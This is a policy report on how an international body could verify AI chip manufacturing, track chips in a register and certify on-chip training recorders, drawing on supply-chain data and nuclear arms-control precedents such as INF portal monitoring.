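# Verifying AI Chip Production and Certifying Training Recorders: What an International Body Would Need and How Long It Would Take to Set Up

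## Why chip factories and training recorders are checked together

An AI chip is a processor that data centres use in large numbers to train or run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the largest runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Several proposals for international rules on AI would limit or license the largest runs, and they depend on two checks. An outside organisation, the oversight body, would have to know of every advanced AI chip that factories make. Each chip would also have to carry a training recorder, which is hardware or firmware, on or beside the chip, that keeps tamper-resistant evidence of what the chip computed. As of December 2026, no organisation carries out either check.

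Chip factories and training recorders are checked together because of how the chips are made and how little anyone can tell about a chip by looking at it. A government might reasonably give the two checks to different agencies, since checking factories is inspection work and checking recorders is computer security work.

### From design to server

Few companies design AI chips at scale. The field's unit of measure is the H100, an Nvidia chip, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second counts as two "H100-equivalents". In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5 percent of the total in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the main suppliers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000.

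The American designers send their designs to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. For the most advanced circuits, the fab nearly always belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication. Across all contract chipmaking, Samsung was a distant second in the second quarter of 2026 with 5.9 percent of revenue, and China's SMIC was third with 5.4 percent, according to market figures in Focus Taiwan. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to draw the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

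A finished wafer holds many copies of the circuit, and the next plant cuts it into separate dies. A die needs a fast supply of data to be useful for AI, so it is combined with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which three companies supply. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (the figures are rounded), as Jie reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026). Advanced packaging joins the die to the memory. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC dominates advanced packaging too, with a process called CoWoS that sets the parts side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

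Manufacturers discard dies and packaged chips that fail testing, so a wafer count never gives an exact count of working chips. Shavit noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that the plants that handle wafers after the fab are more scattered than the fabs. Cutting and testing plants are more scattered than those for advanced packaging, where TSMC has no rival of similar size.

Assemblers then mount the chips in servers and racks. Foxconn has roughly 40 percent of the AI server market, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. The broker KGI (2026) estimates that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron together meet 80 to 90 percent of demand for Nvidia's current racks. It expects shipments to rise from 25,000 racks in 2025 to between 65,000 and 70,000 in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die finishes fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about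 eight weeks before it ships.

In 2025 the four largest American designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, laptops and network equipment. An inspector counting wafers in a TSMC fab would therefore mostly be counting other products. AI chips become easy to recognise only at packaging.

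### What an outsider can see of a training run

An outsider can see a building, its cooling plant and perhaps its electricity bill, but can't tell from these what kind of model is being trained. Shavit observes that training runs meant for social benefit and for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they run and how they are arranged.

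It is hard to tell whether a data centre is training AI models, and being very large and busy is only weak evidence that it is. MIRI's *Summary* notes that most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI; the *Summary* condenses a longer report by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart.) Most chips are also outside the companies best known for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

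Developers will not agree to the obvious remedy of letting inspectors read their code and data, because these are their most valuable secrets. A government with military projects will be even less willing.

### Shavit's three parts

Shavit's paper proposed a way around this in March 2023, and later proposals have drawn on it. The first part of the proposal is the recorder. At random moments, firmware on the chip copies the portion of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. It then stores a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice no other set of numbers would produce.

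Second, the developer keeps a transcript of every training run: the training data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved during training. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the transcript that accounts for it. The two sides then check, on computers they both trust, that this training would have produced the hashed weights. Inspectors learn whether the run followed the rules, but they don't see the raw data.

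The third part is supply-chain monitoring, which tracks each chip from the fab to its owner and records it in a chip register. Inspectors examine a random sample of the registered chips.

Inspections of training recorders are reliable only if the register lists every chip an owner has. Suppose a forbidden run used a share *q* of an owner's chips. An inspector who examines *s* chips at random will miss all the chips used in the run with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. If *q* is 1 percent, about 230 inspections give a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. (Shavit's full formula gives a slightly higher number, because some chips will not have logged anything in the period.) But this calculation assumes that the sample is drawn from all the owner's chips. If the run took place on unregistered chips, *q* among the registered chips is zero, and inspectors will find nothing however many they examine,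 even if the recorders work perfectly.

With a complete chip register but no training recorders, the oversight body would know only who could carry out a large training run. An inspector could find all 100,000 of a company's chips in their racks and still not know what the chips were used for last month.

Transcripts are also not enough on their own, because a developer could submit careful transcripts of its permitted runs and leave out the others. But without transcripts, a recorder provides only the fingerprint of a fragment of some model, and nobody could tell how large the model was or whether it was allowed.

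In Shavit's scheme, supply-chain monitoring is meant both to count chips and to make sure that each one has the features that make its log trustworthy. The second purpose matters because a chip that leaves the factory with a doctored recorder is about as useful to a cheat as one that was never registered.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches much the same division from a different starting point. A verifier has to confirm that owners are using their chips as declared, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. The paper also suggests that whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies could supply evidence on all of these points without relying on the chips, and with little preparation. It is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know of a violation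 and how loyal they are.

### Finding a violation and acting on it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. Enforcement means imposing consequences once a party is found to have broken it. Shavit's scheme is almost entirely verification and ends once inspectors know whether the rule was kept. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals for international control, also stop at detection and do not settle what response would deter a violator.

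Some equipment blurs the distinction between verification and enforcement, such as a chip that an authority could switch off remotely. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such equipment and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Refusal to cooperate also falls between verification and enforcement. Shavit would treat it as a sign of guilt, as auditors do, so the oversight body would not have to prove what the refusal concealed.

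A domestic regulator can demand records, fine a company and prosecute its directors, and the company does not control the courts. An international verifier inspects a state, and has to assume that the state may use all its resources to cheat. The state could order several firms to lend a few chips each to a secret training run, so that an audit of any one firm would probably miss it. It could press a chipmaker to build a hidden flaw into the recorder's firmware. It can also keep the chips in its own buildings for as long as it likes, which is enough to defeat most current chip security. To catch runs spread across firms, Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as though one owner held them. The response to physical tampering is to look for the damage afterwards.

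These answers are expensive, and MIRI acknowledges that some of them would be excessive for domestic use. A recorder good enough for a national regulator may therefore fall far short of what a treaty between rivals would need.

### Where chip monitoring falls short

The chips already sold are the largest gap, and it has grown since 2023, when Shavit wrote of hundreds of thousands of chips, many without suitable security features and some perhaps impossible to find. By the end of 2025 the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. Although they write of "chips", their total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, so it probably measures computing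 power, whereas a register would have to list physical chips. The estimates are also imprecise: most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations per training run. At the speed Shavit assumes for an H100, 10^15 operations per second, a million of these chips would pass the highest limit in about twelve days, or perhaps a month at realistic efficiency. But someone would have to gather and power them unnoticed, which is hard.

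Small training runs escape detection because catching them would take too many inspections. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 24,000. Even smaller runs can use gaming hardware, which the scheme deliberately excludes. As algorithms improve, a given ability takes less computation, so more of the runs that worry governments will be small and hard to catch by inspection.

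The scheme also cannot recall a model once a forbidden training run has finished, because the owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on ordinary consumer hardware. A finding a month later may justify a penalty, but the model will still exist.

A cheat could also spread training over many sites. MIRI warns that watching only the big data centres would push cheats towards small ones. It recommends tracking chips instead, though for other reasons: many data centres train no AI, and the chip supply chain is easier to secure because it has few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can identify a site of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites are much harder to detect, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in an unremarkable 12-metre container. Dispersal helps a cheat little if the chips are registered and have working recorders, because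 the log stays with the chip, but it is a serious problem if the chips at small sites are unregistered.

### Four waits

How long it would take before such rules could bind anyone is really four questions, and the answers overlap in time.

The agreement comes first in law, though not always in practice. States have to agree on a text and ratify it, and a treaty binds nobody until it enters into force. The institution then needs inspectors, procedures and rights of access. MIRI thinks inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras almost immediately with existing technology, so the delay for those tasks would be political and administrative.

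Hardware takes longer to develop. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip recorders and external monitoring devices until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Engineers can start that work before any treaty exists, and each year of early work shortens the wait afterwards.

The AI chips already installed can stay in use for several years, and each one without a recorder leaves a gap in verification until its owner retrofits it, retires it or puts it under guard. Epoch AI points out that sales have risen so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power. If sales kept growing this fast, most computing power would have a recorder about two years after recorders became standard on new chips. But some of the proposed treaties would also cap chip production, which would keep old chips a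 large share of the total for much longer.

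## Confirming from outside how many chips a factory makes

Any forecast of when most chips will have recorders depends on how many new chips are made. Today that number comes from the companies that make and sell the chips, or from analysts who estimate it from sales reports. External confirmation of manufacturing means an outside body checks the number. Its inspectors count or sample what goes into a factory and what comes out, then compare the result with the factory's declaration, which is its formal report of its facilities, equipment and output.

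A company's audit of itself, however accurate, cannot confirm its output to a treaty partner. TSMC has strong commercial reasons to track every wafer, but its auditors answer to TSMC, and a treaty partner worries most that a government may have told the company what to report. Export licensing is no substitute, because a licensing office decides whether a particular sale abroad may go ahead, largely on the seller's account of the buyer, and has no reason to count chips that stay in the country.

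Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies for its Ascend AI chips despite export controls, as The Decoder reported. Those dies came from some of the best-documented factories in the world. If an outside body had counted large dies at the fab and matched them to finished chips, someone would have had to explain where millions of them went.

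### Three ways to make chips in secret

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed design for such a check. Baker, who was later lead author on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, imagines a treaty under which each state reports to an international organisation every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory and every machine that makes such chips. Baker does not recommend the design as policy, but uses it to show that nearly every method in it has a close precedent in nuclear arms control.

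A state that wanted to make chips secretly under this treaty could understate the output of a declared fab, install undeclared machines in a declared fab, or build a secret fab.

Baker suggests detecting understated output with instruments on the chipmaking machines or on their power supply. A meter on a lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, could log every wafer that passes through. Inspectors would also compare the fab's purchases of raw wafers and chemicals with its declared production, and watch the exits around the clock for unreported shipments. Baker judges that the meters, combined with searches for undeclared machines and some checks further down the supply chain, would catch a serious violation at least 90 percent of the time. This figure is an informed guess and does not come from a trial in a working fab.

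To find undeclared machines, inspectors have to search the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, checks a plant's design against the real structure and sends inspectors during construction, so that the owner can't add hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres, and Baker's earlier paper applies it to fabs. It works less well on an existing fab, because inspectors have to start from the owner's drawings. Exit monitoring also helps if the guards check what comes in, since a large machine or its parts must enter through a door. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also propose registering the equipment and having inspectors visit at random to check that each machine is in the right fab and on the right production line.

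A secret fab has to be found before anyone can monitor it. To find one, Baker relies on satellites and other national intelligence, the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The sales records are promising because fabs need so much purchased machinery. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, put equipment at up to 80 percent of the cost of building a fab, and found that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90 percent of the equipment market.

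The nuclear record shows that the oversight body would depend heavily on its members' spies. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures started none of these investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

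A body that checks fabs must also be able to follow up on tips. Under the IAEA's older agreements, the agency could demand a special inspection, but people thought this proper only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, so it rarely did. The fab body would need to be able to demand inspections on much weaker evidence.

Baker finds at least five layers of defence, including checks at data centres, against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites. Five independent checks that each caught half of all attempts would together catch 97 percent. But independence is a strong assumption, because one government can pressure the fab, its suppliers and its power company at the same time.

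### What the yield can hide

To convert a meter's count of wafers into the count of chips that a treaty covers, inspectors would need to know the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. They would check it with a material balance, in which everything that entered the plant has to be accounted for as product, waste or stock.

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month for an AI chip so large that only 62 dies fit on each wafer. (The numbers are illustrative, and stock is constant.) The true yield is 70 percent, but the fab declares 67 percent.

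| Per month | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dies cut from them | 620,000 | 620,000 |
| Working dies | 415,400 | 434,000 |
| Rejected dies | 204,600 | 186,000 |

The number of hidden dies is the number of wafers times the dies per wafer times the amount by which the fab understates its yield: 10,000 × 62 × 0.03 = 18,600. If each die becomes one chip as fast as Shavit assumed an H100 to be, a month's hidden dies could carry out 10^26 operations in about two months at full speed. Understating the yield leaves the wafer count correct, whereas hiding as many working dies by leaving wafers out of the books would mean concealing about 429 wafers a month, which both the meters and the purchase records could expose.

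Inspectors could catch this lie by checking the fab's rejects. The fab declares 204,600 dead dies a month but has only 186,000. If inspectors required it to keep its rejects and destroy them under supervision, it would need 18,600 fakes a month convincing enough to pass when inspectors tested a sample.

Inspectors could also measure the yield directly by retesting some wafers. If the yield of single wafers typically varies by 10 percentage points around the average, a random sample of 100 wafers, or 1 percent of the month's output, would estimate the average to within about 2 points. Inspectors would then usually detect a yield that the fab had misreported by 3 points. The difficulty is getting the fab to allow the test.

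Counts from other factories further limit how many chips can be hidden. If each chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the 18,600 hidden dies need 111,600 stacks a month, and the companies that sell the stacks have their own records. If the memory makers supply only enough for the declared dies, the cheat can get the missing memory only by overstating losses at the packaging plant. If the plant claims to ruin 2 percent of the chips it assembles but really ruins 1 percent, that frees about 4,150 finished chips a month, compared with the 18,600 that the false yield seemed to offer, and the remaining hidden dies go unused for lack of memory. To hide more, the cheat needs a memory maker's help, and the three big ones are South Korean and American.

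Stockpiles weaken this check. Huawei has supplemented Chinese memory with stocks of foreign memory, slower substitutes and smuggled stacks, according to Epoch AI. A state that expected a treaty could buy memory early, and inspectors would have to find and count that stock before they could rely much on their balance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) includes a draft treaty article on chip production. Under this article, Article VI, monitoring would start at fabrication and cover memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, subject to tracking. Selling chipmaking equipment would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, because a state that built up a chip industry and then left the treaty could keep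 making chips for years. The council could also cap yearly production to stop members from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

Under the strictest clause, plants that the treaty's technical body cannot track must stop making AI chips until it can track them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Confirming that a plant makes nothing is far easier than confirming an output figure such as 415,400. But a fab that stopped making AI chips and kept making phone and laptop chips would still be running, so it would look much the same from above.

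Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex they have not written. They think AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips for now, because they have large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Until someone writes the annex, the draft specifies which factories must admit inspectors but not what the inspectors may measure.

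### Factory secrets

Chipmakers will object to almost all of this. The yield determines what a working chip costs to make, so a customer who knows it can bargain harder and a rival can tell how far behind it is. The process, a sequence of hundreds of steps and settings, is even more valuable. The material balance would reveal the yield, because anyone who knows how many dies went in and how many good ones came out can calculate it.

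The usual reply is to limit what inspectors can see. For data centres, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting them examine only randomly chosen chips or racks. Article VII of the MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive data centres, though its authors concede that unequal treatment could look unfair. A fab could have a similar arrangement, in which meters report the number of wafers but not the settings, and inspectors stay out of the rooms with the process tools. Baker warns that examining the chipmaking machines would be more disruptive and raise stronger secrecy concerns than examining the finished chips.

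Each restriction makes dies easier to hide, and the example gives a rough idea of how much. Every percentage point of yield that inspectors can't check leaves room for 6,200 hidden dies a month. A fab might offer to report a single yield for everything it makes, to keep the yield of each product secret. If AI dies were 12 percent of the total, about their worldwide share of advanced logic dies in 2025, the same 18,600 hidden dies would change the combined yield by less than 0.4 points. To detect that change as reliably as before, inspectors would have to test roughly 7,000 wafers instead of 100.

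Inspectors could instead count finished chips at the packaging plant, without trying to determine the fab's yield. This protects the fab's secrets well and gives an accurate count of chips packaged at declared plants, but it would not reveal loose dies being sent to a secret packaging line. Which loss of certainty is tolerable depends on how hard it would be to package chips in secret. At present, the memory supply makes that quite hard.

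Precedents give some reason to think that companies and states would accept limited access. Nearly every state has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in the 1980s by letting each other's inspectors live beside missile plants.

### Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988, banned a class of missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had been making. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant on the other's territory, at all hours, for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how this worked. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans began work at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and watch the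 gates but could not enter the plant.

Votkinsk was the harder site because the factory was still making a legal missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was inside, where the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

The negotiators gave the Americans two ways to tell the missiles apart. Eight times a year, inspectors could pick a missile and look inside its open canister. If the plant had shipped 100 missiles a year (an invented figure) and one was an SS-20, eight random checks would have had only an 8 percent chance of finding it. So the United States also won the right to X-ray the railcars with a machine called CargoScan, which measured the missile's second stage without opening anything.

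Magna was a private, working rocket-motor plant, so it is the closer match for a chip factory. According to FAS, the American authorities and the plant's owner, Hercules, put a two-mile fence around 185 acres, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through it each week. The Soviet inspectors watched every vehicle that left but inspected only cargo big enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II, the banned American missile, at first using a tape measure and a measuring rod.

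Many of the 30 Americans who watched the exits of the plant at Votkinsk also did other jobs. A contractor, Hughes, supplied up to 23 of them under a $1.8 million contract. They included engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks (FAS lists them). A nurse who worked there said that everyone also took 12-hour shifts watching the traffic, day and night.

The monitoring teams arrived within about a month of the treaty's entry into force, but the equipment took much longer. The Soviet team was monitoring traffic from its own data centre at Magna by mid-October 1988. At Votkinsk, the Americans were using basic equipment, such as closed-circuit television and traffic gates, by June 1989. CargoScan required Soviet engineers to put up buildings and Soviet officials to approve documents and operating procedures. Engineers installed its X-ray unit in January 1990.

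The two sides then disagreed over whether CargoScan was ready. On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound until 9 March, when plant officials took it away. Two more railcars left unscanned that day. The American secretary of state protested, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. CargoScan was working by the end of the month, according to FAS, almost 21 months after the first inspectors had arrived. The Moscow Times reports that CargoScan was the only part of the treaty's verification to run late, and that opponents in Washington cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify peace.

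*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the longer report behind MIRI's *Summary*, rates inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible in less than a year. Experience at Votkinsk suggests that this estimate is about right for guards, cameras and gates, but too optimistic for any custom-built instrument that the host has to approve. A wafer meter inside a production machine would be such an instrument, and the machine's manufacturer would want a say as well.

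Exit monitoring was also easier with missiles. An SS-20 needs a railcar, so the inspectors could ignore anything small. The 18,600 hidden dies in the example would weigh under 30 kilograms and fit in a few suitcases, so inspectors at a fab would have to check staff bags and waste bins as well as lorries. But fab owners already limit what people carry in and out because they worry about theft and contamination. Inspectors could build on those controls, provided they could verify the results without relying on the owner.

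### A state with its own fabs and toolmakers

The discussion so far assumes that the fab's owner lets inspectors in, even if grudgingly, and that foreign suppliers keep honest books. Either assumption could fail in China. It has its own fabs and AI chip designers and a growing equipment industry, and it might join a treaty late or stay out.

China's AI chip output is still small compared with Nvidia's, mainly because memory is in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay near 1 percent through 2028. Huawei conceded in September that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030, and the weaker performance of Huawei's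 chips to become the main limit after that. Counting memory is therefore a good check on China's chip output now, but it will be a worse one in a few years, when more of the memory comes from factories that foreign inspectors can't visit.

Even a small share of Nvidia's output provides a lot of computing power. Four percent of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025 is about 118,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in ten days and pass the MIRI draft's 10^24 limit in under three hours.

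Outsiders' estimates of Chinese production are also a weak basis for a material balance, because shipment figures show little about what Chinese fabs made in a given year. The Decoder reports an estimate of 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and a projection of 805,000 for 2025, many of them built from the stock of TSMC dies. Huawei's own projections for 2025 and 2026 mix dies in inventory with new production and depend on internal guesses about yield, according to a news report relayed by IEEE ComSoc.

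Long production times and low yields also make the accounting harder. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that China's SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three at TSMC. A plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month would have some 80,000 in progress at any time, instead of 30,000, and inspectors would have to count them all. SMIC's yields are well below TSMC's, and probably less stable, which would make a false figure easier to defend.

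Koopmanschap and Barten think that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise calls a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build. Koopmanschap and Barten add that covert production will become easier if dangerous models come to need less computing power, since simpler chips from smaller plants would then be enough. Even so, they expect hidden data centres to become impossible to find before hidden fabs do.

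The Chinese record so far supports them on detecting the buildings, but outsiders have missed, or learned late, who was behind some plants. Verdict reported that in 2023 the American chip industry's association told Bloomberg about five plants with alleged ties to Huawei that would use sanctioned American equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes Huawei's fab network as state-backed, fast-growing and actively getting around export controls. Satellites can photograph such plants, but an analyst could not tell from the pictures which company gave the orders or which chips were being made.

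Purchase monitoring works when the toolmakers are in other countries and will share their order records. It is the method weakened most as China learns to make its own tools, because no foreign government will see those sales. Huawei has launched its own chipmaking equipment venture, SiCarrier, and SMIC's current process for AI chips does not need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

If the state admits inspectors late, the balance lacks an opening figure. If inspectors reached the fab in the example after two years, when it had processed 240,000 wafers, and could establish only that its yield was between 40 and 60 percent, the uncertainty would come to almost 3 million dies, about as many as Huawei stockpiled from TSMC. Inspectors could narrow it with purchase records, machine logs and staff interviews, but the state would have had two years to prepare all of these. From then on they could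 count new production as well as anywhere else, but the old uncertainty would remain until the earlier chips wore out.

If the state never admits inspectors, other governments must rely on satellites, spies and trade data. The MIRI draft would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty, which would slow a country that imports its tools much more than one that makes its own. Estimates like Epoch AI's can still put a rough upper limit on how many chips the country makes. That could reassure its rivals that it is far behind them. But 118,000 H100-equivalents a quarter fall within the margin of error, so the estimates could not show that the country was keeping to a limit of 10^24 operations.

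## Records of production, storage and transfer

A production count no longer shows where chips are once they leave the factory. A year later, they may be in a distributor's warehouse, a data centre on another continent or a repair shop. The chip register records where each chip is so that inspectors can find the ones they want to examine.

### What an entry contains

The main proposals describe the register only in outline. Shavit would link each chip's identifier to its owner and update the link when someone resells or damages the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would add the location, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would continue the record until the chip's destruction. An entry that did all this would need roughly these fields:

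| Field | Contents | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number in the hardware, readable by software | Matches the object to its entry |
| Production lot | Wafer batch, packaging plant, date | Ties the entry to the factory's count |
| Features | Model, speed, memory, networking, recorder version | Shows which rules apply and what evidence the chip should hold |
| Owner | The legal owner and whoever controls it | Exposes shell companies |
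| Location | Site, then rack or storage container | Tells inspectors where to go |
| Status | In transit, stored, installed, in repair, missing or destroyed | Shows which kind of check is possible |
| History | Each transfer, repair, loss and destruction, with dates and signatures | Identifies who last held a missing chip |

Someone could copy a printed serial number onto another chip, so the identifier needs protection. Makers often burn serial numbers into the hardware. A chip can also hold a secret cryptographic key and prove its identity by signing a message, which a copy without the key can't do. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says current chips probably couldn't protect the key from a capable state.

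The owner field is also hard to fill in accurately, because a buyer can hide behind a chain of companies. Exporters can search corporate filings for links between them. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers this search effective for screening buyers before a sale but useless for monitoring them afterwards.

### One chip from wafer to shredder

If a fab in Taiwan made chips for an American designer, it would record the wafers' lot number, and inspectors would check the fab's wafer count against their own. Staff would then pack the wafers in a container, close it with a numbered seal that breaks if anyone opens it, and record the seal's number. The packaging plant would check the seal, count the wafers and sign for them. Shavit wants secure, verifiable transport between the fab and the packaging plant.

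Each chip's own entry starts at the packaging plant, because many dies never become working chips. The plant joins the die to its memory, tests the chip and reports its identifier, lot and features. The server assembler signs for the chip, mounts it and adds the server's serial number to the entry.

The finished server may be stored in a distributor's warehouse, where cameras monitor the doors and the crate is sealed. The distributor regularly reports a stock count, and inspectors arrive unannounced to recount part of the stock.

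When the server reaches a data centre, the operator signs for it and reports its rack. A chip with power and a network connection is much cheaper to check, because trusted servers can send it a challenge and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds of the challenge is at most 500 kilometres away. Avellar suggests using this timing check first and following up anomalies with a video walkthrough or a visit. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a cheat could stage it or generate it with AI. A thief who extracted the chip's key could also defeat the timing check by having another chip answer in its place.

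An owner could hide working chips by reporting them as broken beyond repair. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips reports that 3 percent fail beyond repair each year, when the true figure is 2 percent (both rates are invented). Each year it would gain 1,000 working chips that the register lists as failed. Inspectors would therefore want to see the failed chips and test a few.

A chip's record ends with its destruction. This is the most tempting entry to fake, because nobody looks for a chip recorded as destroyed. A witness has to read the chip's identifier before it is shredded, because nobody can identify a chip from its fragments. Shavit proposes that the oversight body investigate when an owner reports that many chips were lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

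The signatures form a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the chip at each step. If a distributor ships 1,000 chips and the data centre signs for 990, the missing ten stay on the distributor's account until someone finds them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that this gives every company in the chain a strong reason to watch for diversion.

That incentive works on companies that fear a penalty, but it works badly when a government controls both the sender and the receiver, because the government can order them to sign for a delivery that never took place. Their records would then show no discrepancy, and only a visit to the chip's supposed location would reveal that they were false.

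### Why stored chips need watching

An owner could keep chips in storage and switch them on later. Until then, the chips draw no power and give off no heat, so satellites and electricity meters can't detect them. They also can't answer a location challenge, and Avellar notes that timing checks give little visibility during shipping and warehousing. A training recorder can't reveal them either, because an idle chip has no activity to record. Baker points out that uranium centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent.

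*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within years or even months. This is a good argument about commercial competition, since a company that relies on a 2024 stockpile will fall behind its rivals. It is much weaker for a treaty with a fixed limit on training runs, because old chips can still perform 10^24 operations, although they take longer and use more electricity. If the treaty also slows the development of new chips, old ones will keep their value for longer.

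An owner can't start using stored chips overnight, because they need power, cooling, networking and racks. Epoch AI estimates that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, which implies about 7 megawatts for 10,000 of them. If the owner of 10,000 stored chips also had an empty hall with that much power and cooling, it would be a warning sign. But a state could prepare the hall under another name and install the chips within weeks, so inspectors would have to check stored chips often enough to notice them leaving.

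Stored chips take little work to monitor. If 10,000 chips sit in 100 sealed containers, an inspector can check the 100 seals and open only a few containers at random. Baker lists seals and cameras ("containment and surveillance") and unique identifiers among the methods inspectors already use at declared nuclear facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests moving chips to a small number of monitored data centres, where companies would still own and use them. The same could be done with spare chips.

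### How many chips to check

The sampling rule for catching a forbidden training run also works for finding missing chips. Let *N* be the number of registered chips and *M* the number that are missing or altered. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one, inspectors set the chance that *n* random checks all miss, (1 − *M*/*N*)^*n*, equal to 1 − *p*. (This treats the draws as independent, which is very nearly true for a large register.) Solving for *n* gives:

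*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Suppose the register lists 10 million chips and 10,000 are missing, so *M*/*N* is 0.001. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, *n* = ln(0.1) / ln(0.999), which is about 2,300 checks. The number of checks depends on the share of chips missing, not on the size of the register, so 1,000 missing out of a million would also take about 2,300.

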